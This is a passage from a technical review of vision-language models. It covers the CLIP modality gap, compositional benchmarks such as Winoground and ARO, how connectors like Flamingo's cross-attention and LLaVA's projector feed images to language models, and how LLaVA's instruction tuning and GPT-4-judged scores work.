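Liang and colleagues traced the gap to initialisation. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. Pairs of embeddings from a randomly initialised ResNet, for instance, had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Two encoders with different random weights produce different cones, so the gap exists before training begins. The loss then preserves it. When Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other at a temperature of 0.01, the loss rose from its minimum at the original distance of 0.82. At higher temperatures, moving the embeddings closer no longer raised the loss.

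They also trained two small CLIP models from scratch. In the first, the gap between image and text embeddings was 1.19 at the start and 1.30 after training. In the second, they rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings before training, which cut the gap to 0.04, but it grew to 0.75 during training. The starting position therefore affects the size of the final gap, but training can create a gap even when there is almost none at the start.

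In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) removed the difference between modalities. They trained two image encoders on 2,048 pairs of identical images, starting with the two sets of embeddings overlapping. After the contrastive loss had reached zero, a linear classifier could tell which encoder an embedding came from with 100% accuracy, up from 50% before training. They proposed the name "contrastive gap" because the loss had produced the separation without any language input. However, the centres of the two sets of embeddings were only 0.06 apart. The experiment is good evidence that the loss can separate two encoders' embeddings, but it does not account for a gap as wide as CLIP's.

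A similar experiment with harder data produced a much wider gap. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave two encoders with identical starting weights two randomly distorted versions of each handwritten digit. At a temperature of 0.01 the centres ended 0.75 apart. From about 0.09 upwards the distance was only 0.07, and a classifier could do no better than guess which encoder was which. Their explanation concerns items that the network cannot rank correctly. At low temperature, the loss for such an item is roughly

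$$\mathcal{L}_i\approx\frac{\max_j a_{ij}-a_{ii}}{\tau},$$

where $a_{ii}$ is the similarity to the right partner and $\max_j a_{ij}$ the similarity to the wrong one that beats it. If the ranking can't be repaired, training can still lower the loss by squeezing all the similarities towards one value. That packs the other encoder's embeddings into a tight cluster some distance away. A simulation by Liang and colleagues points the same way: the barrier between the modalities appeared when two of six pairs were mismatched and vanished without the mismatch. Distorted digits are easy to confuse and identical photographs are not, which may be why the two experiments gave such different distances.

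In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) attribute the gap between image and text embeddings to the training data. A caption mentions a few things in a picture and omits the rest, and the image alone doesn't determine which. This limits how closely a matching image and caption can align, so much of the remaining improvement comes from pushing mismatched pairs apart. Since CLIP's loss compares only images with texts, this also pushes the two modalities apart. They tested this explanation with images of digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other attributes, changing how many of these the captions named. Fuller captions gave a smaller gap, and with complete captions training closed even a gap that was large at the start. They then trained CLIP models on web images with half or three-quarters of each caption deleted, and the gap widened as the captions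 got shorter.

These accounts are mostly compatible. A low temperature combined with pairs that no encoder can match perfectly would produce a wide gap, whatever makes the pairs hard to match. In web data, the main reason is probably incomplete captions.

The theoretical analyses disagree more sharply. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) proves that the gap is zero at the minimum of the loss, even when each modality occupies a cone. The gap remains only if the embeddings collapse into two different lower-dimensional subspaces, and then it equals the smallest possible angle between those subspaces. The paper concludes that this dimension collapse is the true origin of the gap. Chowers and colleagues reply that collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient, and produce a gap from clusters that vary equally in every direction. They study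 the path that training takes instead of its ideal end point. If two tight clusters start far apart, training first removes the variation within each cluster along the line between them. Once all images share one value along that line and all texts share another, attraction and repulsion cancel in that direction and the gap stays fixed. Their theorem assumes separated clusters at the start, so it explains why a gap persists better than why one grew from 0.04 to 0.75.

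### Closing the gap

If the gap were only a leftover from training, removing it afterwards should not reduce accuracy. Yi and colleagues compared three ways to remove it from a released CLIP model. The table gives the angle between the image and text centres, and zero-shot accuracy in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 angle | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet angle | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
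| Unchanged CLIP | 74.7° | 89.0 | 71.0° | 63.3 |
| Shift images towards texts | 7.0° | 81.0 | 51.7° | 60.4 |
| Delete the few coordinates that differ most | 72.5° | 14.9 | 69.7° | 49.5 |
| Project both onto a shared subspace | 5.4° | 86.4 | 50.4° | 62.5 |

All three lost accuracy, including the projection that Yi and colleagues derived from their theory. They think the projection lost accuracy because it assumes that images relate to one another exactly as their captions do, which is not true in CLIP.

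Sharma and Saxena (2026) show in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* why the effect depends on the task. Across 23 encoder-dataset pairs, a single direction accounted for between 94.4% and 99.9% of the squared distance between the centres. In classification, class names differ slightly in their position along that direction, so shifting the images along it raises or lowers each class's score. This changed 27% of predictions and lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 58.7%. Deleting the direction also hurt ordinary retrieval, in which every candidate comes from the other modality.

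But deleting the direction helped greatly when images and texts shared one index and a search had to find the matching item in the other modality. Without the deletion, a query retrieved items of its own modality first, as the dog photo in the toy example would retrieve the cat photo, and NDCG@10 was 0.0002. Deleting the direction raised it to 0.216, and subtracting each modality's own average and rescaling raised it to 0.242. The second method also raised classification accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered recall in ordinary retrieval by only 0.014.

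Closing the gap can also make predictions more stable. Chowers and colleagues moved the text embeddings only in a direction perpendicular to all the variation among them. This changes an image's squared distance to every caption by the same amount, so the ranking of captions does not change. Accuracy held steady, and the model changed its answers less often when noise or rounding disturbed the embeddings. Widening the gap can help too. When Liang and colleagues increased it from 0.82 to 0.97, CLIP put fewer photographs of faces from every racial group into crime-related or non-human categories.

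Retraining with a different loss gives mixed results. Fahim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with extra terms that spread the embeddings out and pull matching pairs together. The distance between the centres of the image and text embeddings fell from 0.66 to 0.08, and zero-shot accuracy rose slightly, but these were weak models, with ImageNet accuracy of 13% to 15%. When Mager and colleagues tested similar terms on a stronger CLIP, ImageNet accuracy fell from 51.9% to 43.6%. A high temperature almost eliminated the distance but cut accuracy to 15.5%. Mager and colleagues' own method swaps a share of the images and texts within each batch, so that some of the wrong answers come from the same modality as the query. Swapping 1% reduced the distance from 0.88 to 0.12 and raised ImageNet accuracy to 54.0%. Swapping 50% reduced the distance further, but accuracy dropped to 46.3%.

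A small gap can also partly reflect how distance is measured. In *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations*, Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (2026) replaced points on a sphere with lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one. With a linear adapter on the COCO photographs, the distance between centres fell by 97%, from 0.647 to 0.021. Relative to the spread within each modality, it fell by only 35%, because distances between such lists tend to be smaller overall. Text-to-image retrieval was slightly worse than with the ordinary adapter, at 0.691 against 0.711.

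### Word order and relations

The second limit is that a single vector may not retain word order. If a text embedding were just the sum of its word vectors, "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" would have the same embedding. CLIP's text encoder can take order into account, but its training rarely requires this. A batch of random web captions almost never contains two with the same words in a different order, so recognising the horse and the grass is usually enough to match an image to its caption.

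Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built the *Winoground* test to measure whether models can tell apart captions that use the same words in a different order. Each of its 400 examples has two images and two such captions, like "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model passes the text part if it picks the right caption for both images, and the image part if it picks the right image for both captions. A model that scored the pairs at random would pass each part 25% of the time. CLIP passed the text part 30.8% of the time and the image part 10.5%, while people scored close to 90% on both.

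*When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the ARO benchmark (attribution, relation and order), which tests the same weakness on a larger scale, with more than 50,000 cases. It gives a model an image and two captions, one true and one with two words or phrases swapped. CLIP chose the true caption about 60% of the time on relations and attributes, where guessing gives 50%. Fine-tuning CLIP with altered captions as extra wrong answers raised its relations score to about 80%.

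Some of that improvement may have had little to do with images. In *SugarCrepe* (2023), Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues found that text-only models could beat vision-language models on ARO and similar tests. Swapping words often produces nonsense, such as grass eating a horse, which a model can reject without seeing the image. They wrote a new test in which the wrong captions were as fluent and plausible as the right ones, and the reported gains from fine-tuning shrank considerably. Winoground does not have this flaw because each caption is correct for one of the two images, so a model that ignored the images would choose the same caption both times and fail.

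The experiments by Schrodi and colleagues suggest one reason for the weakness. Most contrastive models they measured organise their embeddings more by object than by attribute, although attribute words are more common than object words in the captions of LAION-2B, a large web dataset. The bias depends on how predictable a word is from the picture. A caption of a red car nearly always mentions the car and only sometimes the colour, so an encoder trained to predict the caption does best by concentrating on the car. When they trained five models, each on captions that always named one chosen factor, such as colour or thickness, each model became biased towards its own factor. Reducing the bias may not fix the weakness, though, because lower object bias did not go with better attribute recognition across the released models.

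Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found that CLIP's image and text embeddings each contain the information about which attribute belongs to which object, but the cosine similarity between them doesn't reflect it. Applying a learned linear map to the text embeddings before the comparison substantially improved the matching of attributes to objects. So, at least for attributes, two embeddings can contain the same information without being close.

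### Do separately trained networks grow alike?

All the models above learned from matched pairs. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that as models improve, even those trained separately on different kinds of data converge towards one shared statistical model of the world. If so, a vision model and a language model would arrange pictures and their captions in increasingly similar ways without sharing any training data.

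Their measure compares neighbours because two separate networks have no common space in which to compare vectors directly. For each of 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia, it finds the ten nearest images according to the vision model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model, then counts how many pairs appear in both lists. Identical lists score 1, and unrelated models would score about 0.01. Scores rose with the quality of the language model, but the highest was only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten on average.

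*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the measurement with up to a million pairs and found that the upward trend weakened. In a collection of 1,024 varied pictures, the nearest neighbour of a church may be the only other building, and two models can agree on it by matching only the rough topic. A million pictures include many churches, so agreement probably requires much finer distinctions.

Another problem is that wider and deeper networks get higher similarity scores on several common measures even when they have nothing in common, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling which item corresponds to which, recomputing the score each time, and using the results as a baseline. After the correction, the convergence that global measures had shown largely disappeared. The networks still agreed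 about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also separates relations from distances, and extends the comparison from local neighbourhoods to the overall structure of the data.

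Even joint training does not guarantee that image and text embeddings agree beyond the nearest items. For each class in several datasets, Schrodi and colleagues averaged the image embeddings and the text embeddings separately, then compared how the two modalities ranked the other classes by closeness. On a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 0.5 means unrelated ones, CLIP scored 0.34 with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and about 0.5 with sets of a hundred classes. CLIP can usually find the right caption for a photograph of a dog, but its image embeddings may place dogs closer to foxes than to sheep while its text embeddings do the reverse.

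## How does a language model take in an image?

CLIP and similar models can score how well a caption fits a picture, but they cannot write the caption. Writing it takes a language model, whose input has to be a sequence of vectors like its own word embeddings. Most vision-language models therefore join a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model with a connector, a trained part that passes the encoder's output to the language model. The connector usually uses the encoder's whole grid of vectors, rather than the single vector that CLIP compares with a caption, because a question may be about a small part of the picture.

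A language model can take in the grid in two main ways. With cross-attention, the image stays outside the prompt, and new layers inside the language model draw information from it. With token insertion, the connector turns the image into extra tokens placed in the prompt beside the words, and the model's existing self-attention processes both. Flamingo made cross-attention popular in 2022, but most later models use token insertion.

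### Flamingo

Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) built *Flamingo* from two pretrained networks. One was a 435-million-parameter image encoder that they had trained with CLIP's contrastive loss, and the other was Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, in sizes of 1.4, 7 and 70 billion parameters. They froze both networks and trained only the parts that connect them.

The first of these parts is the Perceiver Resampler, which shortens the encoder's output. It is a six-layer transformer with 64 learned query vectors, which start out the same for every input. In each layer, the queries attend to the image features and to one another. The output has one vector per query, so a small photograph, a large one and a 30-frame video clip each become 64 vectors.

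New cross-attention layers, in which the text supplies the queries, then bring the 64 vectors into the language model. If $h$ stands for the text vectors at some layer and $v$ for the image vectors, the new layer computes

$$h' = h+\tanh(\alpha)\,\mathrm{CrossAttention}(h,v).$$

$\alpha$ is a learned gate that starts at 0. Because $\tanh(0)=0$, the new layer adds nothing at first, so the model's initial outputs are exactly those of the original language model. The slope of tanh at zero is 1, so training can change $\alpha$ from the start and gradually increase the image's influence. A feed-forward layer with its own gate follows each cross-attention layer. The smallest Flamingo has these additions before every layer of the language model. The largest has them before every seventh layer, where they add 10 billion trained parameters to 70 billion frozen ones.

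A mask controls which image each word can use. In a prompt with a dog photo, its caption, a cat photo and a question, the question's words attend only to the cat photo's 64 vectors. Information about the dog can still reach them through ordinary self-attention over the caption. Alayrac and colleagues found that this mask worked better than letting words attend to every earlier image. It also let the model handle more images than the training sequences contained, which was at most five each.

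The training data included 43 million web pages with the pictures left in their original places in the text, along with about 2.1 billion captioned images and 27 million captioned videos. It is often unclear whether a sentence on a web page describes the picture above it or the one below, so for each page the training procedure chose at random to match all the text with either the picture above it or the one below.

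### Flamingo's evidence

Flamingo's main attraction was that it could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, as text-only models such as GPT-3 already could. Alayrac and colleagues tested it on 16 benchmarks of image and video understanding. With 32 examples and no change to its weights, the largest model beat the best fine-tuned systems on six of them. (The caption of the results table gives seven wins, but only six appear in the scores.) On OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, it scored 57.8 against 54.4 for a system fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. On VQAv2, a general question-answering test, it scored 67.6 against 80.2 for a system trained on 444,000. Four of the six wins came on benchmarks that were not used to design the model, so they are better evidence than the other two.

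These results are now dated, but the experiments on Flamingo's design still matter because later work overturned some of their findings. Alayrac and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the 3-billion-parameter model. They calculated an overall score by dividing the result on each of five benchmarks by the best published result for that benchmark, then averaging the five ratios.

| Change to Flamingo-3B | Overall score |
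|---|---|
| None | 70.7 |
| Cross-attention before every fourth layer only | 68.8 |
| Ordinary transformer instead of the resampler | 66.7 |
| No gating | 66.5 |
| CLIP's image encoder instead of their own | 64.9 |
| Language model unfrozen | 62.7 |
| No captioned images in training | 60.9 |
| Language model started from random weights | 57.8 |
| No interleaved web pages in training | 53.4 |

Removing the web pages from the training data hurt performance more than any other change, including changes to the architecture. This makes sense because the test prompts contain several images and texts in a row, a form that captioned images never have. Removing the gates also made training unstable. Unfreezing the language model lowered the score by 8 points, which Alayrac and colleagues attributed to catastrophic forgetting, in which the model gradually loses what it learned from text. All of these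 runs were shorter than the final training run, so the exact differences are less reliable than the ranking.

### BLIP-2 and LLaVA

BLIP-2, from 2023, also uses learned queries to represent an image with fewer vectors, but it puts those vectors in the prompt. Its connector, the Q-Former, is a small transformer that takes in the encoder's vectors and 32 learned queries. It passes only the query outputs to the language model, which processes them like words. The language model needs no new layers, and the trained part can be much smaller than Flamingo's.

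LLaVA's connector is simpler still. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) took the grid of features $Z$ from CLIP's image encoder and multiplied it by one trained matrix $W$:

$$H = WZ.$$

Each column of $Z$ describes one patch, and the matching column of $H$ is a vector of the same length as a word embedding. The same matrix $W$ converts each patch separately, so the number and order of the patches do not change. With 1,024 numbers per patch and 4,096 per word embedding, $W$ has about 4.2 million entries, whereas Flamingo's resampler alone has 194 million parameters.

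Liu and colleagues first trained only $W$ on captioned images, keeping everything else frozen, so that the language model could use $H$ without being changed itself. They then trained the language model too, on questions and answers about images. They chose a single matrix partly because it let them test different training data quickly, and mentioned the connectors in Flamingo and BLIP-2 as options for future work. Later versions of LLaVA use two layers instead of one, and *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) describes a similar two-layer projector in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL.

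### What an image costs

A projector that keeps every patch makes prompts long. With 14-pixel patches, a 224-pixel square image has 16 × 16 = 256 patches and a 336-pixel one has 24 × 24 = 576. A Flamingo-style prompt with 32 images at the higher resolution would take 32 × 576 = 18,432 tokens before any text. Flamingo passes 64 vectors per image through cross-attention, so they take up no room in the prompt.

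| How the image enters | Vectors per image | Prompt tokens for 32 images |
|---|---|---|
| Projector, 224-pixel image | 256 | 8,192 |
| Projector, 336-pixel image | 576 | 18,432 |
| Projector, 336-pixel image, each 2 × 2 block of patches merged | 144 | 4,608 |
| Resampler with 64 queries, outputs inserted in the prompt | 64 | 2,048 |
| Q-Former with 32 queries, outputs inserted in the prompt | 32 | 1,024 |
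| Flamingo: 64 queries, then cross-attention | 64 | 0 |

(Flamingo does put a short marker in the text where each image belongs.)

Inserted tokens also take up memory until the conversation ends, because a language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every layer to avoid recomputing them as it generates text. This becomes a serious problem with long videos.

### Why token insertion became more common

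Token insertion is popular despite these drawbacks. In 2024, Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues compared the two methods in *What matters when building vision-language models?*, while building Idefics2, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They first trained only the new parts, as in Flamingo, then also adapted the pretrained networks with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. The scores are averages over four benchmarks.

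| What they trained | Cross-attention | Token insertion |
|---|---|---|
| New parts only | 66.7 | 60.3 |
| New parts and LoRA additions | 67.3 | 69.5 |

Cross-attention performed better than token insertion while the networks stayed frozen, but worse once they were trained too. A likely reason is that a frozen language model has to process inserted image tokens with layers trained only on text, and a small connector can do little to compensate. Cross-attention adds its own trainable layers, which in this case gave it 1.3 billion more trained parameters than token insertion. Those extra layers matter less once the language model itself can be trained.

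So the case for cross-attention depended heavily on freezing, which was done for fear of forgetting. When Laurençon and colleagues unfroze everything, training broke down even at low learning rates, so they used LoRA instead. They did not check whether the adapted models had become worse at text-only tasks, as Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Building and better understanding vision-language models*.

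Large developers have since dealt with forgetting by mixing text into the training data. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba first trained only the connector, on 67 billion tokens, then unfroze the whole model and trained it on about two trillion more. The data combined images with ordinary text. The largest Qwen3-VL beat its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks, so the damage seen in Flamingo is avoidable at that scale.

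Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025), in *CASA*, made the closest comparison so far. They added vision to the same 2-billion-parameter language model by each method, using the same data and training procedure. Cross-attention was only about 1.5% worse on average. It was slightly better on a test of science diagrams (66.2 against 64.6) but clearly worse on charts (75.9 against 80.0) and infographics (51.8 against 55.3). Earlier cross-attention models lagged much further behind, and Böhle and colleagues attribute much of that gap to older training recipes.

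Their analysis suggests that some gap remains because the language model can refine inserted image tokens layer by layer, whereas cross-attention leaves the image vectors as the encoder produced them. When Böhle and colleagues also passed the vectors through the model's feed-forward layers, the average score rose from 54.7 to 56.0, with the gains on documents and on text in photographs. But training then needed almost as much memory as token insertion.

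Cross-attention still has a large advantage for live video. In a simulated captioning task, Böhle and colleagues' cross-attention model could handle 6.8 frames per second, compared with 1.2 for the token-insertion model, and used about a fifth as much memory. The cross-attention model attends only to the latest frame, and a small marker token after each frame carries forward a summary of what came before. On video benchmarks, a version of Qwen2.5-VL converted to this method scored 3.9% below the original on average.

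For general-purpose models, however, accuracy on documents and the convenience of leaving the language model's structure unchanged have mattered more. Meta used cross-attention to add images to Llama 3 in 2024, but Llama 4, released in 2025, projects image patches into embeddings that enter at the first layer. An and colleagues found that the dominant design in 2026 was still a vision encoder with a projector that maps its features into the language model.

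### Larger images and fewer tokens

Early image encoders expected small square pictures, which made small print on a scanned page illegible. A common remedy is tiling, in which the software cuts a large image into pieces of the size the encoder expects, encodes each piece separately, and adds a shrunken copy of the whole image to give the model some view of the overall layout. With tiling, Idefics2 represents an image as four pieces and one copy at 64 tokens each, for a total of 320 tokens. Tiling improved its results most on tests that involve reading text, and also raising the resolution of the pieces helped very little. The weakness of tiling is that the encoder processes each piece without the others, and the shrunken copy loses fine detail.

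The alternative is an encoder that accepts images of any size and shape. For Qwen3-VL, Alibaba continued training SigLIP 2 on images of varying resolution, stretching its position information to fit each one. The connector then merges every 2 × 2 block of patches into one token. With 16-pixel patches, each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a 1,024 by 768 image becomes 768 tokens and one twice as wide and high becomes 3,072. In Idefics2, keeping the original shapes scored 72.1, compared with 73.1 for resizing every image to a large square, but used less memory.

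How far can a connector compress an image? The answers conflict. Laurençon and colleagues reduced 729 vectors per image to 64 with a resampler, and the average score went up by 8.5 points. Using 128 gave no further improvement. Böhle and colleagues found the opposite when they compared full insertion, at up to 1,156 tokens per image, with a Q-Former:

| Type of test | Full insertion | 128 queries | 32 queries |
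|---|---|---|---|
| High-resolution documents and charts | 74.2 | 62.7 | 56.0 |
| Text in photographs | 74.5 | 70.8 | 67.0 |
| General questions | 60.6 | 57.8 | 56.9 |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. Only one of the four benchmarks in the Idefics2 experiments mainly tested reading text, and Böhle and colleagues also saw small losses on general questions. The Idefics2 experiments also used frozen networks, where the resampler provided most of the trainable capacity. Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues later concluded that 64 tokens are enough for most tasks but not for those that need extensive text recognition.

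Many newer connectors compress less and keep the grid. Qwen's models and InternVL merge neighbouring patches, which cuts the number of tokens to a quarter while each token still belongs to a definite place in the picture. Others vary the number of tokens. InternVL-3.5 has a router that gives 256 tokens to regions rich in content and 64 to plain background. An and colleagues report that this halves the redundancy. Google's Gemma 4 lets the user choose the number of tokens, high for reading documents and low for simple recognition. For video, Kimi K2.5 averages patches across consecutive frames, since neighbouring frames are usually almost the same.

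### Features at several layers

A model can also receive more image detail without a longer prompt. The original *DeepStack* (2024) uses 2,880 visual tokens, but the image takes up only 576 places in the prompt. A 336-pixel view of the whole image supplies 576 tokens, which enter the prompt as in LLaVA. A 672-pixel version supplies the other 2,304, in four groups of 576. At each of its first four layers, the model adds one group to the vectors already in the image's 576 places. *DeepStack* reports gains on charts, documents and other images full of text.

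Qwen3-VL adapts the idea by using features from three intermediate layers of the encoder instead of a larger copy of the image. Fine visual detail may survive better in these layers than in the final output. Separate connectors project the features, and the model adds them to the first three layers of the language model.

Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested which of these entry points determines the answer. They recoloured an object, for example from red to blue, in the version of the image that reached one entry point, left it unchanged at the others, and asked the model what colour the object was. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers changed when the object was recoloured at the later entries, and only 5% when it was recoloured in the prompt. In the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, 65% to 74%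 changed when it was recoloured in the prompt, and none when it was recoloured at the later entries.

Qwen3-VL's later entries can still be useful. On a synthetic test, blurring the image everywhere lowered both versions' accuracy by 50 points. Keeping the later entries sharp recovered 48 of those points in the larger model but only 8 in the smaller. DeepStack's answers followed the later entries when its inputs conflicted, but removing those entries hardly reduced its accuracy on ordinary questions about objects' attributes. Entries that determine the answer in a conflict can therefore be unnecessary for ordinary questions, and a model's architecture is a poor guide to how it uses its inputs. For systems where one machine encodes the image and another runs the language model, Du and colleagues cut the transmitted data by 49% with similar accuracy by sending only DeepStack's prompt tokens,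 at higher precision.

### Where and when

Text is a one-dimensional sequence, but images have two dimensions and video has three. If a model reads a grid 24 tokens wide row by row, each token comes 24 places before the one directly below it, so the position codes have to mark the two as neighbours.

Most language models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of numbers in every query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so that the dot product depends on how far apart two tokens are. Some pairs rotate quickly and distinguish nearby tokens, while others rotate slowly and track long distances. Qwen2-VL extended this to images and video by dividing the pairs into three blocks, for time, height and width, but this gave each axis only part of the range of speeds, which hurt performance on long videos. Qwen3-VL assigns pairs to the three axes in turn. If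 there were twelve pairs, ordered from fast to slow, time would get the first, fourth, seventh and tenth rather than the first four.

Qwen3-VL also marks time in video differently from its predecessor, which tied position numbers directly to clock time. That produced very large, widely spaced numbers for long videos and required training on many frame rates. Qwen3-VL instead puts the time in ordinary text, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames. This makes the prompt slightly longer, but the language model already handles text.

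### Models without a separate vision encoder

Some models have no vision encoder. Fuyu, which Adept released in 2023, cuts an image into patches and passes the raw pixels through a single linear layer into the language model. The argument for this is that an ordinary encoder produces the same vectors whatever the question, so it may discard the detail the question is about, while raw patches keep everything. But Fuyu scored well below the best models of its size, and when Google tried the same approach with PaliGemma, performance dropped notably.

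The approach returned at larger scale in 2026. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) describes the version in Google's Gemma 4 12B Unified. The model groups 16-pixel patches three by three, so each token covers 48 by 48 pixels, or 6,912 colour values. One linear layer between two normalisation steps turns those values into a token. A 960-pixel square image becomes 400 tokens.

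Researchers disagree about what the encoder contributes. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), models without an encoder did worse at visual understanding than models with one, even though the encoder started from random weights. Widening or deepening the language model by 0.4 billion parameters, to match the encoder's size, did not close the gap. This suggests that the benefit comes from having part of the network dedicated to vision, not necessarily from pretraining it. Earlier experiments by Shukor and colleagues found no inherent advantage for an encoder.

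Scale may account for some of the conflict. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison in which encoder-free models started behind but improved faster as computing power grew. Its own experiments estimate how much information a model takes from an image by measuring how much its prediction error changes when the image changes. The small encoder-free models in these experiments picked up far less about the layout of an image than models with a pretrained encoder. Production-scale encoder-free models scored about ten times higher than the small ones, within the range of recent models that have encoders. Making the small models bigger did not help, which leaves a pretrained language model, more image-text data and training in stages as possible explanations for the difference.

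Some new models, including small ones, still use separate encoders. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (October 2026) describes a family of models of about 2 billion parameters that share one language backbone and have newly built vision and audio encoders.

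## How does instruction tuning teach a model to answer questions about images?

A connector gives a language model access to an image, but it does not teach the model to do what a user asks. When BLIP-2 was shown a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a taxi and asked what was unusual about it, it replied only that a man was sitting on the back of a yellow cab. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model further on example requests with good answers. Developers of text-only models already had such examples in 2023, but very few existed for images, so Liu and colleagues had another language model write image examples for LLaVA.

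### Answers written from captions

Liu and colleagues used photographs from COCO, a collection in which each picture comes with about five captions and labelled boxes around the objects. They gave a text-only version of GPT-4 the captions and box coordinates, but not the pictures, along with a few handwritten sample answers to imitate. GPT-4 produced 158,000 examples about roughly 80,000 images: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers that involve reasoning.

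One photograph shows people loading a car. One caption mentions a black vehicle, another an underground parking area, and a third says that people are trying to fit their luggage into an SUV. A fourth calls the vehicle a van. Each bounding box has a label and four numbers that give the positions of its edges as fractions of the image's width and height. For example, a person at [0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694] is right of centre and takes up 45% of the image's height.

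GPT-4 turned this text into a conversation, a description and a reasoning example. In the conversation, a user asks what type of vehicle the image features, and the answer, a black SUV, combines two of the captions. The description places three people to the left, in the middle and to the right, which GPT-4 could only have worked out from the boxes. The reasoning example asks what challenges the people face, and the answer is that they have a lot of luggage to fit into one car. GPT-4 did not need the picture for any of this, but it would have been guessing if it had given the colour of a suitcase that no caption described.

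### Two stages and one loss

Liu and colleagues trained the model in two stages and kept CLIP's image encoder frozen throughout. The first stage adjusted only the projection matrix, using 595,000 captioned web images. The researchers turned each image and its caption into a short exchange, with a request to describe the image briefly and the original caption as the answer. The second stage also trained the language model and went through the 158,000 examples three times.

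The loss in both stages is the usual next-token loss, but it counts only the answers:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i\in A}\log p(x_i\mid H,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

$H$ is the projected image vectors, and $A$ is the set of positions that belong to an answer, including the marker that ends it. The question is part of the context for every prediction, but the loss leaves out the question's own words because a person supplies them when the model is used. If the model gives "black" a probability of 0.5 at the right place in the SUV answer, that word adds 0.69 to the loss, while a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0. The loss is computed the same way whether or not the image vectors contain enough information to tell that the car is black.

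### What an 85.1% score measures

To test LLaVA, Liu and colleagues chose 30 other COCO photographs and had GPT-4 write one question of each kind about each, 90 in all. LLaVA answered from the picture, while text-only GPT-4 answered from the captions and boxes to provide a reference. In a second call, text-only GPT-4 received the question, the captions and boxes, and both answers, and rated each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The relative score is LLaVA's rating as a percentage of the reference's.

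| Instruction data | Conversation | Description | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three types | 83.1 | 75.3 | 96.5 | 85.1 |
| Descriptions and reasoning | 81.5 | 73.3 | 90.8 | 81.9 |
| Conversations, 5% of descriptions, 10% of reasoning | 81.0 | 68.4 | 91.5 | 80.5 |
| Conversations only | 76.5 | 59.8 | 84.9 | 73.8 |
| None | 22.0 | 24.0 | 18.5 | 21.5 |

Most of the improvement came from having any instruction data at all. Adding about 9,000 descriptions and reasoning answers to the conversations raised the score by another 6.7 points and improved the model's conversations too. The test had only 90 questions, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be noise.

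A score like this is good for comparing versions of one model under fixed conditions, and the judge was consistent. When Liu and colleagues had it rate the same answers three times on a second test, the average varied by only 0.3 points. But the 85.1% compares LLaVA's ratings with those of the reference answers, so it isn't the share of answers that were right. An answer rated 7 against a reference rated 8 gets 87.5%, and so does a 3.5 against a 4. The score also doesn't show that LLaVA was 85% as good as a GPT-4 that could see, because GPT-4 wrote the reference answers without access to the pictures. The judge didn't have the pictures either, so it could not confirm a true detail that the captions left out, or reliably catch a plausible invention. GPT-4 had also written the training data and the test questions, as well as the reference answers, which probably favoured a model trained to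 write like GPT-4.

The second test was harder and avoided some of these problems. It had 60 questions about 24 varied images, including memes, paintings and sketches. People wrote detailed descriptions of the images for the judge. LLaVA scored 67.3%, BLIP-2 38.1% and OpenFlamingo, an open copy of Flamingo, 19.1%. One of LLaVA's mistakes was to say that a fridge contained strawberry yogurt when it contained strawberries and yogurt.

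The other well-known result, 92.53% on ScienceQA, is weaker evidence about instruction tuning. ScienceQA is a set of 21,000 multiple-choice science questions, some with images, and Liu and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA on its training questions instead of the 158,000 examples. This version got 90.92% right, slightly below the previous best of 91.68%. Text-only GPT-4 got 82.69%. When LLaVA and GPT-4 disagreed, they showed GPT-4 both answers and asked it to decide, which raised the score to 92.53%. Accuracy rose even on questions with images, from 88.00% to 88.99%, because some of those questions can be answered without the image.

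### LLaVA-1.5

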